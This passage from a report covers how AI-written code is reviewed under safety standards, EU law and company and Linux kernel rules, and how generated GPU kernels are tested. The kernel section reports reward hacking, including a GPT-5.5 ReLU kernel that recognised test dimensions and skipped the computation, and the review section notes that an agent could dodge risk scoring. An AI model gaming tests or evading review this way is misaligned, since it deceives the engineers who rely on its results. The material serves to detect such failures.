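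The formal requirements seem lighter for a model used as a reviewer, because a tool that only looks for faults may need no more than TQL-5. DO-178C also allows a tool to replace an independent human checker if its work is equivalent. The company would still have to define which faults the model detects and show that it detects them. This would be easier for a narrow job, such as checking a list of coding rules, than for a general instruction to find anything wrong.

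### What aviation regulators have said so far

European and American aviation regulators have written mostly about AI used in or around aircraft, such as systems that interpret camera images, and much less about AI that writes ordinary code. EASA opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA plans to add generative AI later. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA also published a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI and took comments until 12 August 2026.

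A paper that EASA wrote for a 2026 aviation conference comes closer to addressing AI-written code. EASA proposes that the rules for each area include a risk-based filter to decide whether an AI tool needs qualification. The amount of evidence required would depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the tool. This is a principle rather than a rule, but it is consistent with DO-330, where the burden also depends on what the company does with the tool's output.

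ELISA, a project that helps companies use Linux in safety-critical products, discussed AI-based tools at a workshop in June 2026. The slides in ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) describe AI results as always approximate, which fits badly with a qualification process that expects predictable tools. They also raise the question of whether anyone can estimate how many faults such a tool would miss. They conclude, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop". These are working slides with no regulatory force, but they describe the current situation fairly.

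ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) mentions two upcoming standards. ED-324/ARP6983 covers AI in aviation, and its developers plan to publish it at the end of 2026. ISO 22440, a draft on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may matter more for AI-written code because it covers tools that engineers use rather than AI on board aircraft.

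### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

Other industries grade software in a similar way, but level A is the strictest grade in aviation and the least strict in cars and medical devices.

| Standard | Grades, lowest to highest | What sets the grade | Something the top grade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018), cars | ASIL A to D | How bad the injury is, how often the situation arises, whether the driver can control it | A strong recommendation to use MC/DC |
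| IEC 61508 (2010), industrial control | SIL 1 to 4 | How much the system must reduce the risk | Safety assessment by a separate organisation |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), medical software | Class A to C | The worst injury the software could contribute to, after outside safeguards | A detailed design for every unit of code |

ISO 26262 is the closest of the three to the expected-loss rule, since it covers how often a dangerous situation arises as well as how bad it is. Unintended acceleration on a motorway rates high on severity and exposure, and a driver may not be able to control it. Much as in aviation, a company using the standard considers whether a tool could introduce a fault and how likely other checks are to catch it, so a model whose output goes through strong tests needs less evidence that the model itself is reliable. IEC 61508 places tools that help produce the running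 program in its most demanding tool class, which would include a model that writes code.

IEC 62304 covers the software inside an infusion pump but not the software that runs the factory making it. Factory and quality-control software is covered by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025. Under this guidance, a manufacturer first decides whether a software failure could foreseeably endanger patients by compromising the quality of the device. If so, the FDA expects more rigorous testing, often with written steps and expected results. Otherwise, informal tests can be enough, such as having a knowledgeable employee try to break the program, provided that the manufacturer records what it did. An AI-written script that controls a steriliser would normally need the more rigorous testing, while informal tests would normally be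 enough for one that formats a staff rota.

### Whether an agent can be the author or the reviewer

No safety standard applies to most software, because it can't crash an aircraft or overdose a patient. But the retry code in the online shop handles payments, so it may well fall under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract. Version 4.0.1 requires companies to review custom software for security weaknesses before release. If they do this by hand, the reviewers must know about secure coding and can't include the "originating code author", and management must approve the result.

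PCI DSS doesn't guarantee that a second person has read the code, because companies may use automated tools instead of manual review. An AI agent can't count as one of the individuals in a manual review, but the standard doesn't obviously prevent a company from using one as its automated reviewer, provided the agent checks for the weaknesses the standard lists.

The phrase "originating code author" is ambiguous when an agent wrote the code. Read literally, it refers to the agent, so the developer who requested the change may review it, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Treating that developer as an author is safer and takes only one colleague's time.

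SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for protecting code against tampering. In version 1.2, the highest level for source code requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of a program. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised, so an AI agent can't be either of the two. The developer who submits an agent's change can count as one, and a colleague who approves it can count as the other.

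The two approvals under SLSA are meant to stop one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, from secretly changing the program. They don't mean that two people have looked for bugs, because the developer can count as one of the two without having read what the agent wrote. A team that also wants protection against mistakes has to require a careful reading in its own rules.

### What European law requires

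European law focuses on the product and the company that sells it, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and hardware that can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of their products, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and regularly test and review their security. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

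The Act doesn't require a person to read the code, and it doesn't specify how thorough a review must be. It requires care in choosing components from other companies, but leaves open whether code from another company's model is such a component or the manufacturer's own work. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product either way, but the distinction could matter for the paperwork, since a model doesn't come with a supplier's security record for each function it writes.

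The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A company can't escape liability by showing that an engineer approved the code or that a model introduced the defect. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not if it simply didn't look. Member states may exclude this defence.

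The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so other laws would apply to the shop's double charges. Review records remain useful in a lawsuit, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The Directive makes suppliers of defective components liable, but it doesn't settle whether a model's vendor counts as a supplier when the model generates a function.

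The AI Act regulates AI systems, and an ordinary program doesn't become one because a model wrote it. The Act becomes relevant when AI-written code is part of a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants. The provider then needs documented procedures for verifying the design and testing the system. The Act's human oversight requirement concerns people who supervise the system in use, so it doesn't oblige anyone to review the source code.

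### Do these rules already cover AI-written code?

There is a good argument that existing safety standards apply to AI-written code. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C treats the activities it describes as suggestions, so companies can substitute others if they meet the objectives and the authority approves. The committee that wrote the standard also had instructions to keep those objectives independent of technology. Whether code meets its requirements depends on the code, not on who wrote it. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) likewise used a static analyser that needed no information about how the models worked. It tested how well C++ from several models followed MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems, because DO-178C requires projects to define and follow such rules.

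Once a model has written code, the text stays fixed, and engineers can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it without asking the model anything. This weakens the objection that the standards assume an author who understands the design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that AI falls outside normal practice, which relies on a designer who can readily explain every aspect of a system. But the document it describes, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, is about AI in aviation systems, which is a harder case than AI-written code because engineers can't work out a model's behaviour from its internal numbers.

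Part of the objection still holds. In the thrust reverser example, only the code was wrong. Suppose the model had also written the detailed requirements and the tests, and had put "or" in all of them. The code would match its requirements, every test would pass, and the traces would be complete. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the detailed requirements with the higher-level ones that the model started from. DO-178C requires this comparison at level C, but requires someone other than the author to make it only at levels A and B.

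Having a second agent check the code doesn't clearly solve the problem. DO-178C defines independence in terms of different people, and Wu and colleagues found that coding agents often fail on the same tasks. Under the standard, the second agent would also be a tool, so the company would have to qualify it before relying on its results.

Nobody wrote down why the objectives are sufficient. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee broadly agreed that nearly all of them were needed, but agreed much less about why, and still less about why each objective belonged at a given level. The 62 objectives for level C may be enough partly because a trained engineer, who would notice an absurd requirement, was expected to write the code, but there is no recorded rationale to check. Aviation's experience with DO-178C and its predecessors can't settle the question either, because it comes overwhelmingly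 from software that people wrote or that conventional tools generated from people's designs.

The rules cover AI-written code in the sense that a company can submit it and an authority can judge it by the same objectives as human-written code. It is much less certain that meeting those objectives justifies the same confidence, especially at levels C and D, where authors may do most of the checking themselves. A cautious company could apply level B's independence requirements to AI-written code at level C. This would add at most 13 independent checks, including the comparison that would catch the wrong "or".

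## What companies and open-source projects require

Most software falls under no safety standard, so the organisation that runs the code decides who must read it. In March 2026, newspapers reported that Amazon had made a strict new rule about AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied it.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping site failed several times early that month. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that a fault on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders. An outage three days later reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

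On 10 March, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about the outages. The story, carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (each fault spread widely) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also cited an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026), the email said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

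Amazon replied that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

The two accounts cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement is about outages within roughly a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw a version of the note that traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, and a later version without the reference to AI. AI-written code could therefore have contributed to earlier incidents even if Amazon is right about March, but only Amazon's incident records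 could show whether it did.

Amazon seems to have tightened its rules in another way. Internal documents describe a 90-day reset for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' orders and payments. Engineers working on these systems need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes Treadwell promising "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop. Amazon's published statement doesn't mention the reset, but it is compatible with it, because the statement denies rules for people who use AI and the reset applies to changes to certain systems.

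The outages happened, and an AI tool's bad advice contributed to one of them. Whether Amazon ever planned the sign-off rule is still disputed. A rule requiring people to review AI-written code wouldn't have stopped the one incident that Amazon admits, because the AI gave advice and wrote no code. Amazon blames systems that let one engineer's error spread too far, and the remedy for that is to limit how much any change can affect, whoever made it.

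### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel project has published rules for AI-written code, which grew out of its 2025 Maintainers Summit, a small annual meeting of the people who decide which changes go in. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that maintainers there made human accountability non-negotiable, asked contributors to disclose their tools and ruled out purely machine-generated submissions.

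The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires anyone who submits a patch (a proposed code change) to review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. The submitter must also add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. An AI agent may not add this line. The sign-off is a legal statement about where the code came from, so it isn't evidence that the code works. Because submitters review their own patches, the independent check comes from the maintainer, who decides whether to accept the patch.

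The rules are stricter when an AI assistant looks for bugs. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers it, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, build it, test it and disclose anything it couldn't test. It may never send the report itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

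The project has had less success with disclosure. The rules that shipped with Linux 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* cut this to the word "LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and reviewers almost no information. Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to drop the tag altogether, because many people ignored it and nobody had explained why the project needed the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the kernel mailing list. He said the tag was already useful to him because he wanted to know when a patch came from a language model so that he could review it accordingly.

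By October he had changed his mind. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 patches in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. If that guess also held for patches, 80 of every 90 untagged patches would be AI-assisted, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from a missing tag. On 8 October the summit agreed to drop the requirement, and the rules no longer contain it.

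Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed removing the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that by the same logic the project should forbid compilers, since people who can't write machine-level code evidently don't understand what the machine is doing. He instead expects people "to understand what they are doing."

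That standard is sensible but hard to check from outside, and Torvalds's recent work shows how loosely it can be applied. That same month, he used AI tools to make sense of a reported bug in code he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013. Although he had needed a model's help to understand the code, he could reasonably trust the finding because the test showed the failures.

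Some disclosure remains without the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that the proposal left the project's separate guidance on generated content unchanged, and that summit attendees suggested contributors use a patch's cover letter to explain how they made the patch. Kernel developers have also begun to use AI for reviewing. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems.

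### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Other projects ban AI-written code entirely. NetBSD, another operating system, has done so since 2024, and System76 bans AI-generated content in COSMIC, its desktop software, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). NetBSD has since raised $120,000 in donations against a target of $50,000. The article links this to the ban, but the total doesn't show how many donors gave because of it.

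Projects that ban AI-written code do so partly because of licences. A model may reproduce code from its training data, and a project that accepts the result could be distributing something it has no right to. Neither testing nor a reviewer who has never seen the original can rule this out. A ban also saves volunteers' time. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the maintainers of the OCaml programming language turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. They didn't have time to review so much code, even if it was good, and they found AI-written code more tiring to review than human code.

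But a ban, like the kernel's tag, relies on contributors to be honest, because maintainers often can't tell generated code from human code. It probably works best in a small project where the maintainers know most contributors, and worst in one like Linux, where nearly 800 people contributed for the first time in a single cycle.

Some projects accept AI-generated code under certain conditions, or have considered doing so. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that, after a bad experience with generated code, the developers of Mesa, a graphics library, began requiring people to understand any generated code they submit. LWN describes a draft resolution for the Debian project that would have required contributors to label generated code, for example with "[AI-Generated]", understand it fully, and take responsibility for its security and usefulness. It would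 also have barred them from giving private information, such as unpublished security reports, to AI tools.

### How AI companies review their own models' code

Google has engineers approve its AI-written code, while Anthropic's Claude Code team lets a change merge without human approval if its classifier rates the change low-risk.

OpenAI went further in one experiment. Its *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code. A team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised the code until it passed their reviews. People could review a change but didn't have to. The team reasoned that mistakes were easy to correct and that waiting for reviews slowed the work. This argument is plausible for a trial product with few users, where most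 mistakes are reversible, but weak for software that moves money.

### Letting a score decide who reads the code

Like Anthropic's classifier, other systems also predict how risky a change is, and Meta has published some of the most useful measurements of them. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu and colleagues trained models on Meta's past changes, including those that had caused severe faults for users, and used them to rank other changes by how likely each was to cause such a fault. They wanted to know how many of these faults Meta would catch if it held back only the riskiest changes.

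| Share of changes held back | Severe faults caught by a simple statistical model | Severe faults caught by the best language models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Meta built the score to decide which changes to hold back at sensitive times, such as weekends. It didn't test what happens when nobody reads the low-scoring changes, but the figures suggest that if people read only the riskier half, about 11% of the severe faults would be in the unread half.

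Suppose again that 5% of all changes have a serious defect, and that a $100 review catches such a defect half the time. If serious defects were distributed like Meta's severe faults, about 1.1% of the changes in the safer half would have one. The loss at which a review pays for itself would rise from $4,000 to about $18,000, so a company could skip many reviews it would otherwise need. But on the payment path, where a defect would cost $2 million, reviewing even a low-scoring change would save about $11,000 on average.

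A score that predicts only how likely a fault is should therefore not be enough to exempt a change from human review. It should be combined with an estimate of the loss if the prediction is wrong, or with a list of areas that a person always reviews. Osmani's list would be a good start. It covers logins, payments, secrets such as passwords and keys, and input from untrusted users. For such code, he wants a person to think through possible attacks and a security tool to check the change before it merges.

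An agent can also avoid a high risk score unintentionally, for example by splitting one risky redesign into ten small changes that may each look harmless. The system should then rate the ten changes together. The classifier should also run outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could edit the exemption rules and exempt its own changes from review.

A company can measure how well its exemptions work by having people read a random sample of the exempted changes. If they read 300 and find no serious defects, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of exempted changes have a serious defect that reviewers would notice. If reviewers notice only half of the serious defects, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Reading 300 changes takes little work compared with reading all the thousands that were exempted.

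### When nobody could have read it all: the port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic bought the project in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it, so a fault in Bun can affect many developers. AI agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

If the new version is about as long as the old one, the agents produced an average of 34 lines a minute, day and night. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, would need about 1,070 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. To keep pace, the project would have needed at least a dozen people reading eight hours every day. The one engineer could direct the work and investigate failures but could not read all the code.

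A port offers better alternatives to reading the code than a new program does, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so the same tests can check both versions, whatever language Bun itself is written in. People wrote many of these tests before the port began, which makes them more independent than tests an agent writes for its own code, as long as the agents aren't allowed to edit them. Testers can also give both versions the same input and investigate any difference.

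Rust's compiler provides another kind of check by rejecting many memory errors that Zig's compiler allows, such as using memory after the program has freed it. But programmers can mark sections of Rust as "unsafe" to get around some of these rules, and Bun needs such sections because it relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++. With only a few days for people to review the code, those sections are probably the best ones to read.

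These checks provide little evidence about behaviour that no test covers. Users may depend on an undocumented quirk, and the new version may be slower or use more memory in situations the tests don't create. A staged release can reveal some of these problems, and going back is fairly easy while the old version still exists. Not reading every line is therefore much easier to justify for a port like this than for half a million lines of new code, which would have no earlier version to match.

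### Should AI authorship or consequences trigger a review?

The kernel's tag and NetBSD's ban depend on who or what wrote the code, which mainly affects the chance of a serious defect. Amazon's reset and Osmani's list depend instead on how much damage a defect would do if deployed.

The best argument for authorship rules is that reviewers can learn something from them that the code doesn't show. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code would know to look for invented functions and deleted tests. Volunteers may also want to know whether their comments will help a person learn. At the kernel summit, one developer half-joked that the project should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Licensing questions also depend on authorship, even for trivial code.

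But contributors can easily hide that AI wrote their code, and some have kept quiet about using it because they feared a backlash. Requiring an extra sign-off for AI-assisted changes would give engineers another reason to hide it. The rule also becomes less useful as models write more of the code. If AI writes 80% of a company's changes and a senior engineer must read every one, senior engineers will have little time for the few changes that could do real damage.

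Rules based on consequences are easier to enforce because a program can check which files a change touches. A company can block any edit to its payment code until someone from the payments team approves it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This means the rule also helps catch human mistakes. However, someone has to know which code is dangerous. A change to a shared date function may look harmless even if the payment system uses that function to schedule customer charges.

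Whether a person must read a change should usually depend on the harm a defect could do, since possible losses range from almost nothing to millions, while the chance of a defect varies much less. Knowing which parts AI wrote is more useful for deciding how to read the change. Osmani suggests that every pull request state its purpose, the evidence that it works, its risk level, which parts AI wrote and where the reviewer should look. If the possible harm determines whether review is required, an author who leaves out the AI's part misleads the reviewer about where to look but doesn't avoid the review.

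## Testing a generated GPU kernel

Like the port of Bun, a generated GPU kernel usually has an older version to match. The model normally has to replace a few lines of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, with a faster program that gives the same results. Those lines serve as the reference implementation. The tester compiles the kernel, compares its output with the reference output on varied inputs, measures memory use and speed, and runs the kernel inside the model that will use it.

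Much of the published evidence on this procedure comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks that Stanford researchers released in 2025. A hundred of the tasks involve a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices, another hundred involve a chain of operations, and fifty involve a complete model.

### Compiling the kernel and comparing its output

Compiling turns the kernel into instructions for the chip, and fails if the code breaks the rules of the language. With the strongest models, a tester learns very little from this step. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tried several models on single-operation tasks from KernelBench. All of GPT-5.6's kernels compiled, but about 9% failed the correctness check. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, 68% didn't compile.

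The tester then runs the kernel and the reference on the same inputs. KernelBench uses five sets of random inputs of one fixed size, and accepts the kernel if every output satisfies

|kernel − reference| ≤ τ + τ × |reference|

where τ is the tolerance. If τ is 0.001 and the right answer is 100, the kernel may be off by up to 0.101.

This rule can pass a wrong kernel when the correct outputs are tiny. Softmax, for example, turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. KernelBench's softmax task has 393,216 scores in each row, so the average probability is about 0.0000025. A kernel that outputs only zeros is wrong by about that much, so it passes. Agarwal and colleagues found this weakness in four of 60 tasks at the tolerance for 16-bit numbers (0.01), and in two at the stricter tolerance for 32-bit numbers (0.0001).

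Two kernels in the researchers' own experiments passed this way. One applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 scores instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers treated it as their best result. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and seemed to be 283 times faster than PyTorch. They looked into it only because no chip could have moved the data that fast.

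They suggest three better checks: measure the error relative to the size of the right answers, measure how much of the output the kernel wrote, and test a property that must hold, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these would have caught both kernels.

### Why correct kernels differ in the last digits

The tolerance can't be zero, because the order of additions affects the rounding. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so each addition can introduce an error of roughly one part in ten million. Some of these errors are upward and others downward, so they partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of additions. For a sum of a million numbers, that gives

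1.2 × 10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

This is slightly more than KernelBench's original 32-bit tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so a correct kernel could fail. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that several such steps in a row can bring the error to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, and sets the tolerance at 10⁻³. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. The average speed of its accepted kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the stricter tolerance mostly excluded kernels that compute large sums, which tended to be slow.

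A loose tolerance can hide mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) computes the reference result with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, so nearly all of the difference between the reference and the kernel's output comes from the kernel. It also sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. This takes more work than using one tolerance everywhere, but it makes a wrong answer less likely to pass.

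### Varying the values and the shapes

Many of KernelBench's tasks use random inputs between 0 and 1, so a wrong kernel can easily pass some of them. One task asks for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had exactly the test's dimensions and, if so, returned it as is. Because no input was negative, every answer was right, and the kernel scored a 374× speedup without computing ReLU.

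This is reward hacking, which means producing output that scores well without doing the intended task. Zhang and colleagues call it deliberate because the code recognises the test's dimensions and includes a proper ReLU for all others. In GPT-5.5's defence, the prompt showed it how the test would generate its inputs, so it could have treated "never negative" as part of the task. But a ReLU only changes negative numbers, so nobody would need one for those inputs.

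KernelBench-Verified requires each kernel to pass on four versions of the inputs: the original values, the same values tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. The sign-reversed version caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The tripled and scaled-down versions mostly exposed poor arithmetic.

In one such case, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance, which measures how spread out numbers are, by averaging their squares and subtracting the square of their average. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it fail. The numbers 9,999 and 10,001 have a variance of 1. Their squares are 99,980,001 and 100,020,001, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 99,980,000 and 100,020,000. The rounded squares average 100,000,000, which is also the square of the numbers' average, 10,000, so the calculated variance is 0. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original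 inputs but 0.236 on the tripled ones. It is safer to find the average first and then average the squared distances from it.

The input's dimensions also matter. A GPU processes data in blocks of fixed size, so a row of three scores in a block of four leaves an empty slot. A softmax kernel should fill that slot with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If it uses 0 instead, the exponential is 1, and three scores of 0 each get a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/3. The bug has no effect when the row fills its blocks exactly. When Sarkar tested a kernel with this bug, it passed on all ten regular sizes but failed on six of ten awkward ones.

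Sarkar's full experiment had 15 correct kernels and nine with planted bugs. His test, which used varied shapes and a 64-bit reference, caught all nine bugs and raised no false alarms, while a check modeled on the usual benchmarks passed every faulty kernel. The sample is small, and Sarkar wrote the bugs himself. One bug doubles every output of a common operation and should fail almost any comparison, so his benchmark-style check may have been weaker than the benchmarks' own checks.

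Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because kernel programmers often write for one size so that the compiler can produce faster code, and testing other sizes would penalise that. If a kernel will run at only one size in production, it should reject all others with an error, and the tester can concentrate on that size. Otherwise, the tests need to include awkward sizes, such as 1, 3 and 1,025.

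### Memory, speed and the whole model

A fast kernel can still be unusable if it needs more memory than the GPU has. The tester records the kernel's peak memory use during one run and compares it with PyTorch's. In one KernelBench-Verified task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a kernel that stored rearranged copies of a model's weights to save time. The kernel used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of the speed.

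Timing a GPU is also easy to get wrong. A program hands work to the GPU without waiting for it, so a timer that doesn't wait either will stop before the GPU has finished. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes kernels that exploit this in a list of known hacks. The tester should do a few warm-up runs, wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer, and average many measurements. Agarwal and colleagues once wrongly retracted a real speedup because they had paused between runs, which let the chip slow down.

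A simple calculation can show when a kernel's measured runtime is too short to be real. The ReLU task's input contains 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers, or about 6.4 gigabytes. A real kernel has to read all of it and write an output of the same size. The H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so a kernel that finishes in much less than about 2.7 milliseconds hasn't done all the work.

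The baseline has to be fair too. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, but PyTorch doesn't fully use them for 32-bit numbers unless the programmer turns on a mode called TF32, which takes one line of code. If the baseline leaves TF32 off, a generated kernel can look fast just by using it. PyTorch also has an automatic optimiser, torch.compile, which made some recommender operations four times faster in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. A team that already uses torch.compile should compare the kernel with the PyTorch code it has optimised.

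Finally, the kernel has to help the model that uses it. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and the kernel makes it σ times faster, the total time falls by

s × (1 − 1/σ)

Agarwal and colleagues measured a median speedup of 1.235× among GPT-5.6's verified faster kernels. Such a speedup saves about 0.6% of total running time if the operation takes up 3% of it, and 7.6% if the operation takes up 40%. After profiling real workloads, they estimated that generated kernels could save about 1.3% on a 70-billion-parameter language model and 8.6% on a recommender system. Large language models spend most of their time in code that specialists have already optimised, so there is little left to gain.

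Running the whole model can also reveal errors that the separate tests missed. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took 31 tasks from changes already merged into popular AI frameworks, and put the generated kernels back into those frameworks. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 completed only 18.7% of the tasks on average. The AI model that used the kernel kept its accuracy in 47.7% of cases, and average speed hardly changed. These tasks were harder than KernelBench's, and newer models may do better, but a team should still measure its own model's accuracy before and after adding a kernel.

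### What KernelBench-Verified found

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested seven models in May 2026 and published the results in July. Each model made five attempts at every problem and was scored on its fastest correct kernel. The researchers left out three of the 250 problems because their correct output was always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros immediately, for speedups of up to 235×.

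| Model | Problems solved correctly | Average speed (PyTorch with TF32 = 1) | Problems where it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80 | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48 | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 | 40.9% |

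Under the standard test, GPT-5.5's kernels seemed to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With TF32 turned on and the extra inputs added, they ran only 0.88 times as fast, so a typical kernel took about 14% longer than the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. Twenty-eight percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch.

Most of that fall came from the fairer baseline rather than from wrong answers. On chains of operations, turning on TF32 cut GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra inputs lowered it only a little further, to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more for single operations, where they cut the figure from 1.37 to 1.17. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed on the standard inputs but failed on the extra ones.

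Models can still write fast kernels in some cases. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. But it solved only 84.5% of those problems correctly, compared with 99% in 32-bit arithmetic. The speed comparison also left out torch.compile, which would probably have made PyTorch faster on the harder problems.

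After these tests, 453 kernels were still correct and faster than PyTorch. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to read each one and look for hacks. Both judges flagged the same six. People then reviewed those six and decided that four were real hacks and two were legitimate kernels written for a fixed size.

One of the four kernels calculated an average error over about a billion predictions but matched each prediction with the wrong label. Because the test data were random, the average came out almost the same. Another multiplied a long row of numbers one by one and stopped when the product became too small to store. The product would always become that small with the test's numbers, but in real data an infinity or an invalid value might come after that point and change the result. When the researchers hid the test inputs from the models and asked again, the new kernels for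 all four problems had none of these shortcuts.

Four of the 453 kernels were hacks, which is less than 1%, but the share of wrong kernels was probably higher. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. Counting these, at least 12 kernels were wrong, or 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly for handling invalid numbers differently from PyTorch, which may or may not matter in practice.

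### A softmax that passes every test and then overflows

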